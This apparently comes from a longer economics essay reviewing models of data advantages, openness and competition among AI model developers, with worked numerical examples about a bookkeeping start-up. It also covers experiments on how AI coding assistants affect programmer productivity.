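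Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Is knowledge power?*, point out that a smart thermostat needs little data to learn when its owner likes the house warm. This helps explain why Nest, the first producer, faces strong competition from Ecobee and Honeywell. What a thermostat learns about one household is also of little use in another. Such within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, but gives the incumbent no advantage in winning new ones. A newly opened café has no history with any bookkeeping program, so the founders would compete for it on better terms than for a shop whose habits the incumbent's software has already learned.

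A company with a large stock of data may also lack the data a new product needs. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up that sold an AI agent for arranging meetings by email, on why Google's huge archive of emails and calendars was no threat. The archive contained no examples of people replying to such an agent, so Google would have had to collect them from scratch. Similarly, ten years of sorted payments don't record how shopkeepers respond when software asks them about a doubtful receipt.

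### Free services and data that ages

Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, study free services such as search engines and chatbots. An incumbent with more data competes with an entrant whose basic product is better, and neither can attract users with a low price. Each user picks one of the two in each period and can switch freely.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
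|---|---|---|
| g | The entrant's lead in basic quality (1.1 against 1) | 0.1 |
| D₀ | The incumbent's data stock when the entrant arrives | 0.5 |
| k | Share of its usefulness that data keeps from one period to the next | 0.5 |
| θ | Strength of users' tastes for one service or the other | 1 |
| w | What one unit of data adds to the service for every user | 0.2 to 0.8 |

(Here g, k and w stand for Halaburda and colleagues' v − 1, γ and β, because γ and β already have other meanings in Norbäck and Persson's model.) A firm that serves the whole market for one period collects one unit of data. Users' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the entrant at 0 and the incumbent at 1. A user loses θ times the distance between their taste and the service they choose.

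To see where the balance lies, ask what would keep the market still. The incumbent's data lead of 0.5 fades to 0.25 in one period. To restore it, the incumbent must serve 0.25 more of the market than the entrant does, which means 62.5 percent against 37.5. The user on the boundary between the two groups is then closer in taste to the entrant, by 0.25, and the entrant's basic product is also better by 0.1. Only data can make up for this total of 0.35. A lead of 0.5 units does so if each unit is worth 0.7. In general the balance lies at

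w* = g/D₀ + θ(1−k)

The entrant gains users in every period if data is worth less than w*, and the incumbent does if it is worth more. The table shows the entrant's share.

| Value of data, w | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 55% | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 48% | 54% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
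| 0.8 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's discussion of its own chart swaps the two firms in places. Its main proposition and the proof agree with these figures.)

In the second row, the incumbent starts with 56 percent of users and ends up with none. Its data lead shrinks faster than its majority can rebuild it, and the entrant's gain grows by a quarter in each period. A current majority is therefore a poor predictor of which firm will win. When data is worth little, as in the first row, both firms survive and the better product has somewhat more users.

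The example favors the entrant, though, because the incumbent has collected less than one full period's worth of data. If the incumbent had served everyone for three periods, it would hold 1.75 units, w* would drop from 0.7 to 0.56, and the entrant would attract nobody at w = 0.6. Because the data ages, the stock can never exceed 2 units, so w* cannot fall below 0.55 in this example. When w is below 0.55, the better product gains users however long the incumbent has been in business.

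Stronger tastes help the entrant. If θ rises from 1 to 1.2, w* rises from 0.7 to 0.8, because the users on the boundary already lean toward the entrant and now care more about that preference. An incumbent can also hurt itself by selling its users' personal data. If this made the service worse by 0.05 for each user, the entrant's lead would grow to 0.15 and w* would again rise from 0.7 to 0.8. An incumbent with w at 0.75 would then lose a market it would otherwise have won.

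Halaburda and colleagues take their question from the chatbot market, where they report that ChatGPT and Gemini lost about 5 percent in share during 2025 while the smaller Perplexity and Claude gained. This shift is consistent with the second row of the table, but marketing, prices for business users or new features could equally explain it.

### Why more valuable data helps opposite sides

In Halaburda and colleagues' model, raising the value of data strengthens the incumbent. They report that Hagiu and Wright reached the opposite result in a 2023 article, where making new data more valuable weakens the incumbent when both firms are still learning.

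Part of the conflict comes from whether only new data becomes more valuable or existing data does too. In the example with eight periods of learning against none, doubling the value of future data alone lowers Δ from 3.8 to −0.3, because the entrant has more left to learn. Doubling the value of all data, including what the incumbent already holds, raises Δ to 7.7. Hagiu and Wright's working paper also includes this second effect, for an incumbent further along the same learning curve. In Halaburda and colleagues' model, w applies to all data, so a higher w also makes the stock D₀ more valuable.

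That doesn't explain everything. In their example, the entrant would still lose if the incumbent's initial stock of data kept its value of 0.6 per unit and only data collected after the entrant's arrival became worth 0.8. The entrant's share would be 38 percent, then 31, then 16, then zero. Halaburda and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether users have the same tastes. When they do, one firm takes the whole market at once. When tastes differ, the firms can split the market at a share that balances data against quality, and more valuable data increases the share of the firm that has more of it.

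Prices probably matter at least as much. Hagiu and Wright's entrant can sell below cost and recover the loss once it has learned, so what it will learn later helps it win customers now. They note that if prices were always zero, customers would compare the two products as they stand. In the example, the entrant would then need a lead of 8 instead of 3.8, and the value of future data would no longer affect whether it wins. Bookkeeping software, which shops pay for, fits Hagiu and Wright's assumption better, as long as the founders can raise the money. A free chatbot competing with other free chatbots is closer to Halaburda and colleagues' model.

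### Sharing data once or all the time

Both models include rules that force an incumbent to share its data, and the effect of these rules also depends on prices. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data enabled learning policy implications*, warn that compulsory sharing can leave customers worse off because an entrant that will receive the data anyway has less reason to compete for them.

Suppose an incumbent's product has gained 10 in value from learning, the maximum, and an entrant's has gained none. Without a data-sharing law, the entrant wins if its basic product has a lead of at least about 4.1, though it must sell below cost at first. If a law gives the entrant the incumbent's data at the end of the first period, the entrant no longer gains anything by selling below cost. It then needs a lead of 10 to win the first period, and the incumbent can charge more until the data is shared. By the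 working paper's formulas, the law makes customers worse off if the entrant's lead is between about 4.1 and 10.

The loss in this example is small, lasting one period and never exceeding 5.9 per customer. If the entrant's lead is only 3, the entrant would not have sold below cost even without the law, and the incumbent could have kept its price high permanently. In that case, sharing gains each customer about 63 in present value. Hagiu and Wright show that sharing can backfire, but with these numbers it does so only where competition was already strong.

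Halaburda and colleagues' model has no prices, and firms collect data by serving users, so a sharing rule can't weaken anyone's effort. The rule's effect depends on whether it applies once or continually. Suppose w is 0.8, so that without sharing the entrant would lose all its users by the second period. If the incumbent hands over only a copy of its initial stock of data, the entrant takes 75 percent of users in the first period and all of them in the second. The entrant's better product wins, but the market still ends up with one firm because the feedback loop then favors the entrant.

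If both firms share all their data in every period, neither can build a lead. The entrant's market share settles at 55 percent and the incumbent's at 45, and users choose by quality and taste alone. The average user's benefit per period is 2.1 when the incumbent has the whole market, 2.2 when the entrant has it, and 2.4 with continual sharing, excluding the part of the benefit that is the same in all three cases. Halaburda and colleagues call continual sharing extreme and perhaps impractical. It would require firms to give up intellectual property in every period, and the model leaves out privacy and security. The model also leaves out the cost of collecting data, and therefore the risk that firms forced to share would collect less.

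### Data as something developers buy

In the model market, the cost of obtaining data is a more immediate question than how data grows with use. A developer can collect public text, buy licenses or pay people to write examples, in addition to gathering data from its users. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, treat data as one of three inputs, along with computing power and skilled staff, that give large developers lower costs per user than small ones. Training a foundation model has a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use costs much less, and running it costs little per answer. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and report that spending on computing power for leading models had been growing about threefold a year.

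The rising cost of staying competitive limits how many developers a market can support. If customers pay developers $10 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models, and staying competitive costs each developer $1 billion a year, ten developers can break even. If the market then doubles while that cost triples, only six can. Korinek and Vipra are unsure whether costs or revenues will grow faster. They also describe how easily a rich newcomer could enter. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, ranked among the top three developers within 17 months. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, which had led the field alone a year earlier.

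The three inputs also affect each other. Skilled staff want to work where there is computing power, so an entrant has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. High-quality public text is running out, which favors companies that own search engines, email services or video sites. Website owners have also begun to restrict access, and Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Synthetic data can ease the shortage, but only for developers that can pay for the computing power needed to make it.

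Korinek and Vipra think the data feedback loop exists but is secondary in this market, because usage data is not the main source of improvement in foundation models. They worry more about a loop in which a developer uses its best model to write code and speed up research on the next one. An entrant could buy every dataset on sale and still fall behind a competitor that keeps its strongest model for its own staff.

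### Cheap data for modest models, scarce data at the frontier

The price of training data depends on how capable a model the buyer wants, according to He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*. They measure capability z as the share of tasks a model can solve and write it as

z = 1 − (C + 1)^(−h)

where C is the spending on computing power and h is the quality of the data (their symbol is b). Each extra unit of computing power helps less than the one before, and better data slows that decline. Suppose ordinary web text costs nothing and has quality 0.5, and a curated dataset has quality 1. A developer will pay for the curated data at most what it saves on computing power.

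| Target capability, z | Computing power with web text | Computing power with curated data | Most the developer would pay for the curated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 9,999 | 99 | 9,900 |

For models of modest capability, the curated data is worth about as much as the small amount of computing power used with it, so it trades like any other cheap input and an entrant needs no special data. For the most capable models, the data is worth a hundred times as much as the computing power used with it. A developer without it can hardly compete and may be unable to enter at all.

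The steep rise occurs because data quality is in the equation's exponent. If better data merely halved the computing power needed for any target, the developer would pay the same amount for data as for computing power at every level of capability. Total spending would still grow, but data would never become a separate bottleneck. He and colleagues take the equation's form from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. Those measurements support diminishing returns to computing power, but how much more slowly returns diminish with better data is a separate empirical question.

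He and colleagues also argue that buyers know more about the data than sellers do, whereas with used cars the seller usually knows more. A developer can train small models on a sample to see how much a dataset helps, while a publisher or archive can only guess. Suppose half of all datasets are worth 10 to a developer and half are worth 2, and an owner's guess about its own dataset is right 80 percent of the time. An owner who thinks its data is poor will ask for 3.6, the average value of datasets whose owners think the same. One in five of these datasets is worth 10, and the developer can pick those out and gain 6.4 on each. With 20 owners, it can expect to find two such datasets. The developer's profit grows with the number of sellers, even if competition forces them to charge no more than their costs.

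He and colleagues model a single buyer, so they don't directly address what this means for entrants. But testing data takes computing power and expertise, which established developers have and newcomers often lack. If an established developer bought exclusive rights to the underpriced datasets, the remaining datasets offered at 3.6 would be worth only 2, and a newcomer that couldn't test them would overpay. He and colleagues propose independent certification of data quality to protect sellers, but it would also help entrants.

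They also expect concentration among developers. In their model, AI lets a worker solve any task up to the model's capability, so everyone less skilled than both of two competing models gains the same extra amount from the better one. These workers all buy the model with the larger difference between capability and price. If one model solves 80 percent of tasks and another 78, and serving a customer costs the equivalent of 5 percent of tasks, the leader can charge almost 7 percent and take every customer, even if its competitor sells at cost. A slightly weaker entrant therefore could not survive. This result depends on everyone ranking models on a single scale of capability. If users preferred different models for different work, as they can in Halaburda and colleagues' model, two or more developers could survive.

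### How fast extra data stops helping

These models differ mainly in how quickly extra data stops improving a product. In Norbäck and Persson's model, every unit helps as much as the last, so ten times the data gives ten times the advantage. Halaburda and colleagues also assume that each unit adds the same amount, but in their model data loses value as it ages, which limits how large the useful stock can get. In He and colleagues' model, good data is more valuable the more a developer wants to improve its product. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans's finding that a firm that has fallen behind can benefit from the data feedback loop if the returns to extra data fall fast enough.

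In Hagiu and Wright's formula, the lead an entrant needs depends heavily on how long it takes to match the incumbent's data. Suppose data is worth 10 in total to the product, and the incumbent already has all of it and the entrant none. If a firm gets the full 10 from two periods of customers, the entrant needs a basic product that is better by 1.5. The required lead rises to 4.1 if it takes ten periods and to 7.8 if it takes forty, although the incumbent's data is worth the same in all three cases.

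Experiments that train the same system on more or less data can trace part of this curve, but they usually measure accuracy rather than value to customers. Hagiu and Wright give the example of software that warns drivers of a collision. Moderate use may bring its accuracy to 90 percent, and reaching 99.99 percent may take vastly more use, so the curve looks flat. Yet nearly all of the product's value comes from those last few percentage points, which make it safe enough to trust. The same gain in accuracy would be worth almost nothing in a film recommendation service.

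Bookkeeping is somewhere in between. If the founders' software sorts 97 percent of payments correctly and the incumbent's sorts 99.5 percent, a shop with 2,000 payments a year has 60 mistakes to find instead of 10. A shop whose owner checks every entry anyway may hardly notice the difference, while one that sends its books to the tax office without checking them might pay a good deal to avoid the extra mistakes.

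## Models of why firms open their AI systems

Norbäck and Persson model open source as a reduction in the fixed cost of entry, which they take as given. In practice, companies choose whether to publish their AI models, and one that profits from openness now may later find secrecy profitable. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses the term "strategic market openness" for releases that serve a developer's own goals, such as winning users early. It suggests that Chinese firms may also be using open models to compete under trade restrictions. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, lists reputation and lighter legal duties among the motives for openness, and doubts that open models weaken the dominance of the few leading firms.

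### Know-how and everything else

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj ask two questions about generative AI that the economist David Teece asked about inventions in 1986. Can the inventor stop others from learning how the invention works? Does a firm need something scarce besides that knowledge to make money from the invention?

Azoulay and colleagues think patents protect foundation models poorly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and much AI research may be too abstract to patent. Secrecy protects models better, because developers can withhold a model's parameters and because training one takes skills that people learn by trial and error. But staff change jobs and files leak. Meta's Llama leaked about a week after Meta began accepting requests for access, and by the end of 2023 start-ups and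 academic groups had built 30 percent of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that secrecy is unlikely to keep new developers out for long.

Azoulay and colleagues' answer to the second question is less encouraging for entrants. They list six complementary assets: computing power for training, the capacity to run a model for many users, safety procedures, performance tests, large amounts of non-public training data, and feedback from users. Publishing a model's parameters gives away none of these. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices, so it would still have decided how to train the next Llama even if every earlier version had been free. They compare this with the insulin market, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after the patents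 on their formulations expired.

Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a few large firms to control foundation models, with start-ups confined to applications, much as app makers depend on Apple and Google. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4 in late 2024, which suggests a wider field than this forecast implies. But their best example of fast entry, xAI, had one of the world's richest people behind it, which fits the argument about scarce assets. Azoulay and colleagues also think it is too early to say whether user feedback will give the leading developers a lasting advantage.

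Their main hope for a thriving open ecosystem is a single "rogue" technology giant that uses openness to compete against its rivals. Such a firm could profit from services that run on a free model, absorb improvements made by outsiders, and attract researchers who want to publish. Meta was the obvious candidate. They cite the precedent of Google's Android, which made smartphones cheaper and gave app developers a large market before Google tightened its control, and they warn that Meta might also change its terms. The weakness, according to MIT Sloan's summary of their work, *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, is that the industry would be relying on one leader who "could change his mind".

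The rogue firm can also increase competition among application start-ups. If free models remove the profit from selling models, Azoulay and colleagues expect innovators to move into applications. The bookkeeping founders would then pay less for their model but face more competitors.

### A fee, a degree of openness and a rival

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, work out when openness is profitable for a developer that expects competition. In the November 2026 version, a deployer, which could be the bookkeeping founders, builds a product on an incumbent developer's model, and a rival developer's model arrives in a second period. Openness, written η, covers whatever makes a model easier to adapt, from documentation and tools to downloadable parameters.

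In the first period the incumbent sets a high or a low fee for each unit of use and chooses its openness, η₁. The deployer then decides how well to adapt the model. Reaching quality Q costs cQ²/(1+η₁), and customers use the product in proportion to its quality. If each unit of use earns the deployer r and the fee is w₁, its best choice is

Q₁ = (1+η₁)(r − w₁)/2c

A lower fee or a more open model therefore leads to a better product and more use.

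In the second period the deployer can stay or switch. If it stays, its past use makes adaptation cheaper, because the founders have learned which receipts the model misreads and how to phrase instructions for it. This divides the cost by 1+λQ₁, where λ is the strength of that learning (Xu and colleagues call it k). If the deployer switches, it loses this experience but can still use the tools and technical information that the incumbent published, which divides the cost by 1+η₁. With no later period to protect, both developers then choose full openness, and competition brings both to the low fee. The deployer therefore stays if

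λQ₁ ≥ η₁

This learning differs from the data feedback loop in Hagiu and Wright's model because the deployer becomes better at using the foundation model without the model itself improving.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with r = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Suppose λ is 0.2. With the high fee and full openness, Q₁ is 3.1 and the incumbent earns 7.8. But λQ₁ is 0.6, well below the openness level of 1.5, so the deployer leaves. To keep the deployer without lowering the fee, the incumbent must cut openness to 0.33. Q₁ then falls to 1.7 and first-period income to 4.2, but the incumbent earns 3.75 in the second period, for a total of 7.9.

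The incumbent's best choice is always one of three strategies:

- Harvest: charge the high fee, open fully, and let the deployer go in the second period.
- Defend: charge the high fee and restrict openness enough to keep the deployer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that heavy use builds enough experience to keep the deployer despite greater openness.

The table applies their formulas to this example. Welfare is the sum of all three firms' profits and the benefit to the product's users.

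| Learning, λ | Strategy | First fee | First openness | Use, period 1 | Use, period 2 | Incumbent's profit | Welfare | Welfare with compulsory full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 154 | 154 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 56 | 154 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 9.0 | 145 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 159 | 154 |

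Openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. When learning is weak, the incumbent would have to give up too much current income to keep the deployer, so it publishes everything. When the strength of learning, λ, reaches 0.19, the deployer becomes worth keeping and openness drops from 1.5 to 0.32. Openness then rises gradually to 0.42, as stronger learning does more to keep the deployer. At λ = 0.24 the incumbent switches to the low fee and openness rises sharply to 1.14. An entrant could therefore find the same developer open or restrictive depending on how much customers learn by using its model, even if the model's quality has not changed.

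### When compulsory openness lowers welfare

A government that wants dependable openness could require it. In this model, full openness makes the rival so attractive that the incumbent can't keep the deployer, so the incumbent returns to Harvest and charges the high fee. Where the incumbent would otherwise choose Defend, the fee is already high, so the rule only removes the restriction. At λ = 0.2, the rule raises welfare from 56 to 154.

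The result can reverse where the incumbent would have chosen Dominate. At λ = 0.26, the rule raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, but the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period use rises from 13.6 to 14.1, too little to make up for the earlier drop, and welfare falls from 159 to 154. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap".

The trap is a small exception in the paper's example. It begins at a λ of about 0.257, according to the formulas, and the range of learning studied ends at 0.267. The loss never exceeds 9 percent of welfare, while the gain under Defend nearly triples welfare.

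The trap also depends on the deployer's experience being nearly useless on another model. If using the incumbent's model makes the rival's easier to adapt as well, the incumbent finds the deployer harder to keep. In the example, the trap disappears once the efficiency gained on the rival's model is about 2 percent of that gained on the incumbent's. Founders who keep a well-labeled set of test invoices would probably exceed 2 percent, since they can test any model on the same invoices. If spillovers are weaker, so that the incumbent's publications help with a rival's model less than two thirds as much as Xu and colleagues first assume, the rule no longer lowers welfare at any level of learning they consider, although the incumbent may still restrict openness.

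In a further extension, the rival must pay to enter the model market, which gives the incumbent a reason to be secretive. The incumbent can limit what it publishes just enough to make entry unprofitable. With an entry cost of 5, it would set openness at 0.78, about half the maximum, and the rival would only break even by entering. The incumbent could then charge the high fee in both periods. Compulsory openness lets the rival in, and welfare rises in this example even after subtracting the cost of entry.

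Xu and colleagues assume that the deployer buys access from the developer however open the model is, as a firm does when it pays Alibaba to run one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. This simplification matters a good deal for claim (d), that open-source machine learning makes up for an entrant's lack of data, because it leaves out deployers that run the model themselves or pay another company to run it. Founders who could do either would have little reason to accept a fee of 2.5, so the trap applies more to documentation and tools around a paid service than to downloadable models. But a developer that can't collect a fee also has less reason to release anything.

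### Mergers and subsidies

In the same model, if the incumbent developer buys the deployer, the merged firm stops charging itself a fee and opens its AI model fully, which raises use in the first period. It also ties the product to its own AI model, even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. With the numbers above, the merger raises welfare when λ is above about 0.18 and lowers it below that, because when learning is weak, the deployer would have done better by switching. Letting part of the merged firm's business use the rival's AI model reduces any loss.

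A subsidy for using AI can also reduce its use. Suppose the low fee is 0.8, λ is 0.185 and the government pays 0.5 towards the fee on each unit. The subsidy increases use at any given fee, which makes the high fee more attractive, and the incumbent switches from Dominate to Defend. The fee rises from 0.8 to 2.5, so the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy. Openness falls from 0.64 to 0.38, and first-period use drops from 3.4 to 2.1. This happens only when λ is between about 0.180 and 0.187. When λ is between 0.050 and 0.066, the same subsidy moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, and both developers, the deployer and its users all gain, before counting the cost to taxpayers.

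### What counts as open, and what developers do about it

Governments can also reward openness, so the definition of "open source" has financial consequences. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, though not when the developer earns money from them. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a regulator that sets a minimum degree of openness and penalizes developers that fall short. The developer chooses its openness, ω, between 0 and 1. A specialist, such as the bookkeeping founders, then improves the model for its own field, and the two bargain over the revenue. Opening the model reduces the developer's share of the revenue and gives it only a better reputation in return.

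The specialist improves the model's performance by

ω[1 − s(1−ω) − hω]/2

where s is the developer's bargained share and h is the cost of running the model per unit of revenue. If s is 0.5 and h is 0.01, the improvement is 0.03 at an openness of 0.1, 0.19 at 0.5 and 0.50 at 1. Openness therefore matters greatly to the specialist's work, which is why Qiu and colleagues find that some rules pay off.

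The effect of an openness rule depends on the model's initial performance. In one example, a weak model with an initial performance of 0.1 stays almost closed without a rule, and the specialist improves it only to 0.102. A suitable openness threshold and penalty make both firms better off, because the improvement is large compared with what the developer gives up. When the initial performance is 1, the rule still leads to a better product, but the specialist gains at the developer's expense. If the threshold is too high for the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed. If both are too high, the developer withdraws the model.

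This bears on the dispute over the Open Source Initiative's definition. A strict definition gives entrants more when developers meet it, but it also makes the developers of the best models less likely to try. Qiu and colleagues suggest a penalty that rises with a model's performance. Their economic model has only one developer, however, so a specialist that dislikes its terms can't switch to another. It also measures openness on a single scale, which doesn't distinguish publishing parameters from publishing data.

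### Open models as competition for closed ones

In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a firm competing with another developer decides in each period whether to open its model permanently or keep selling access and decide again later. Its income from selling access depends on the quality of the best open alternative, but the value of opening does not. Staying closed therefore becomes less valuable as open rivals improve, so one firm's release can prompt another's.

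*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the capability gap between the best model and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over its sample period. In the paper's economic model, this narrowing doubles the share of demand that goes to alternatives to proprietary models, from 19 to 39 percent. Developers who use paid models gain the equivalent of 18 to 49 percent of those models' annual revenue, depending on how strongly they respond to price. Proprietary models also lose value about twice as fast, and their makers keep a smaller share of the value they create. Cheaper inputs for application firms today might therefore lead to fewer new models later, including fewer of those that open developers learn from.

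An open model can also help firms that never download it, because they could use it to negotiate a lower price for a closed one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) treats open-weight models as a fallback for firms that bargain with a model provider. In its analysis, a better fallback reduces what the provider can charge but doesn't change how much the provider invests in safety.

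That bargaining power has limits. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that users keep paying several times the price of open models for closed ones, and takes this as a sign that switching is expensive. Some may have other reasons to pay more, such as better answers or, as the paper also suggests, a supplier they can hold responsible when the software fails.

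### Meta and OpenAI

Two releases allow a rough check on these theories. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025, under a license that permits commercial use, but kept its flagship models closed. Meta had made the parameters of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but on April 8, 2026, it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and paid access, without releasing the model's parameters.

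OpenAI's choice fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that developers open their weaker models and sell access to the strongest, as Google already did. It also fits the argument in *Open Sourcing GPTs*. OpenAI acted about half a year after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong open model, and competition may have reduced what OpenAI gave up by publishing a second line of models.

Azoulay and colleagues had warned about the change that Meta made. Xu and colleagues' model could explain it as a move from Harvest to Defend, if Meta came to value its future customers more, but they caution that outside observers can't infer a strategy from a release. Their model also doesn't cover the way Meta became less open. It assumes that a developer can't take back what it has published, so openness never falls between the two periods. Llama's parameters are indeed still in circulation, but Meta became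 less open by building a new AI model and keeping it to itself.

Firms continued to release open models after Meta's change. By August 2026, outside developers had published more than 150,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models on the platform Hugging Face. Other Chinese firms, including Moonshot and Z.ai, also released strong models that year. This weakens the idea that the supply of open models depends on one rogue giant, since several firms with different reasons for openness are less likely to close their models at the same time. Their reasons may still overlap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes the public investment funds, state-financed computing power and vouchers that support Chinese AI laboratories, and a change in Chinese policy could affect many of them together.

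### What an entrant can count on

An open model is safer for the bookkeeping founders than paid access in one respect, because a developer can raise its fee or withdraw a service but can't delete a file from the founders' computers. This matters most if the developer also sells bookkeeping software. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a supplier that competes with its own customers and can give them slower or less reliable service. Doing so increases the supplier's application sales but reduces its income from access fees, because fewer rivals enter. The supplier has more incentive to do this when its own application has a high profit margin, and less when access fees are high or when poor service quickly discourages rivals from entering. Founders who can run the model elsewhere are less vulnerable to this treatment.

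The founders still depend on the developer for the next version. Meanwhile, they build their tests, instructions and habits around one family of models, and an old model loses value as competitors adopt better ones. The open model lowers F, the founders' cost of entry, but the developer's later choices can lower V, the founders' expected profit. Suppose an open model saves them $100,000 at the start, and they see a one in four chance that the developer will close its next version. If moving to another family would then cost them $200,000 in profit, the expected loss is $50,000, which cancels half of the saving. A second open developer whose model works with the same tests would reduce that loss.

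In all of these models, openness makes it cheaper for the founders to adapt an AI model to whatever data they can collect themselves, but it does not give them the incumbent's ledgers.

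## Experiments on development costs and on the value of data

Economic models of entry depend on how much AI lowers the fixed cost of entry, F, and how much extra data improves a product. Theory alone can't supply either quantity, but researchers have measured parts of both. Most of the cost experiments measure the output or speed of programmers, whose employers already log every change to their code. Much of the evidence on data comes from web search, where clicks give a rough sign of whether a result was useful.

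### Coding assistants in large companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomized trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. Copilot then worked as autocomplete, suggesting the next lines of code as a developer typed. Each company gave it first to randomly chosen developers or teams and later to the others. The trials measured the weekly number of pull requests, which are finished pieces of work that developers submit for colleagues to review. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised that number by 26 percent.

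This estimate has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. The separate estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's differed clearly from zero. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42 percent of the participants. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent.

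The figure also applies only to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Between 30 and 40 percent of developers never tried it. At Microsoft, 8.5 percent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two more emails raised the share to 42.5 percent. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the work, but at Accenture the success rate for compiling code fell by 17 percent. Newer and more junior developers at Microsoft seem to have gained the most.

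### Experienced developers and newer tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 developers on 246 tasks that took two hours on average. The developers listed the tasks themselves, all in well-known open-source projects they regularly worked on, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Even afterwards, the developers believed AI had sped them up.

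Both results can be right. A count of pull requests can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces, whereas METR's developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. They also knew their projects well, so an AI assistant had less to add. The bookkeeping founders are writing a product from scratch, so they are probably more like the junior developers at Microsoft.

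METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The 47 newcomers were 4 percent faster, with a margin of error from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some did not take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did held back certain tasks. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours alone but that AI could finish in two. One participant completed none of the tasks he was assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which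 a start-up would save the most.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, their employer, in early 2026. The company had introduced Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which carry out whole sequences of commands for a developer. Engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. Because engineers chose whether to adopt the tools rather than being randomly assigned them, the estimate depends on how well the comparison corrects for differences between adopters and others. It also understates the total effect of AI, since Microsoft's engineers had already been using older versions of Copilot for years.

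Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that some randomized trials at other companies found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found a clear increase. Part of the difficulty is that researchers measure different things. In their literature review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 separate measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a study typically uses five. They conclude that coding assistants can help, but that the evidence supports no simple answer for every setting.

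### From a cheaper task to a cheaper firm

Programming is only part of a new firm's costs. Suppose $200,000 of the founders' original F of $500,000 goes to programming. The table applies each measured effect to that part and leaves the other $300,000 unchanged. The fifth row uses a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

| Evidence | Tools | Effect | Programming cost | F |
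|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–2023 | 26% more tasks finished | $159,000 | $459,000 |
| METR, first trial | Early 2025 | 19% more time per task | $238,000 | $538,000 |
| METR, returning developers | Late 2025 | 18% less time per task | $164,000 | $464,000 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Agents, early 2026 | 24% more work merged | $161,000 | $461,000 |
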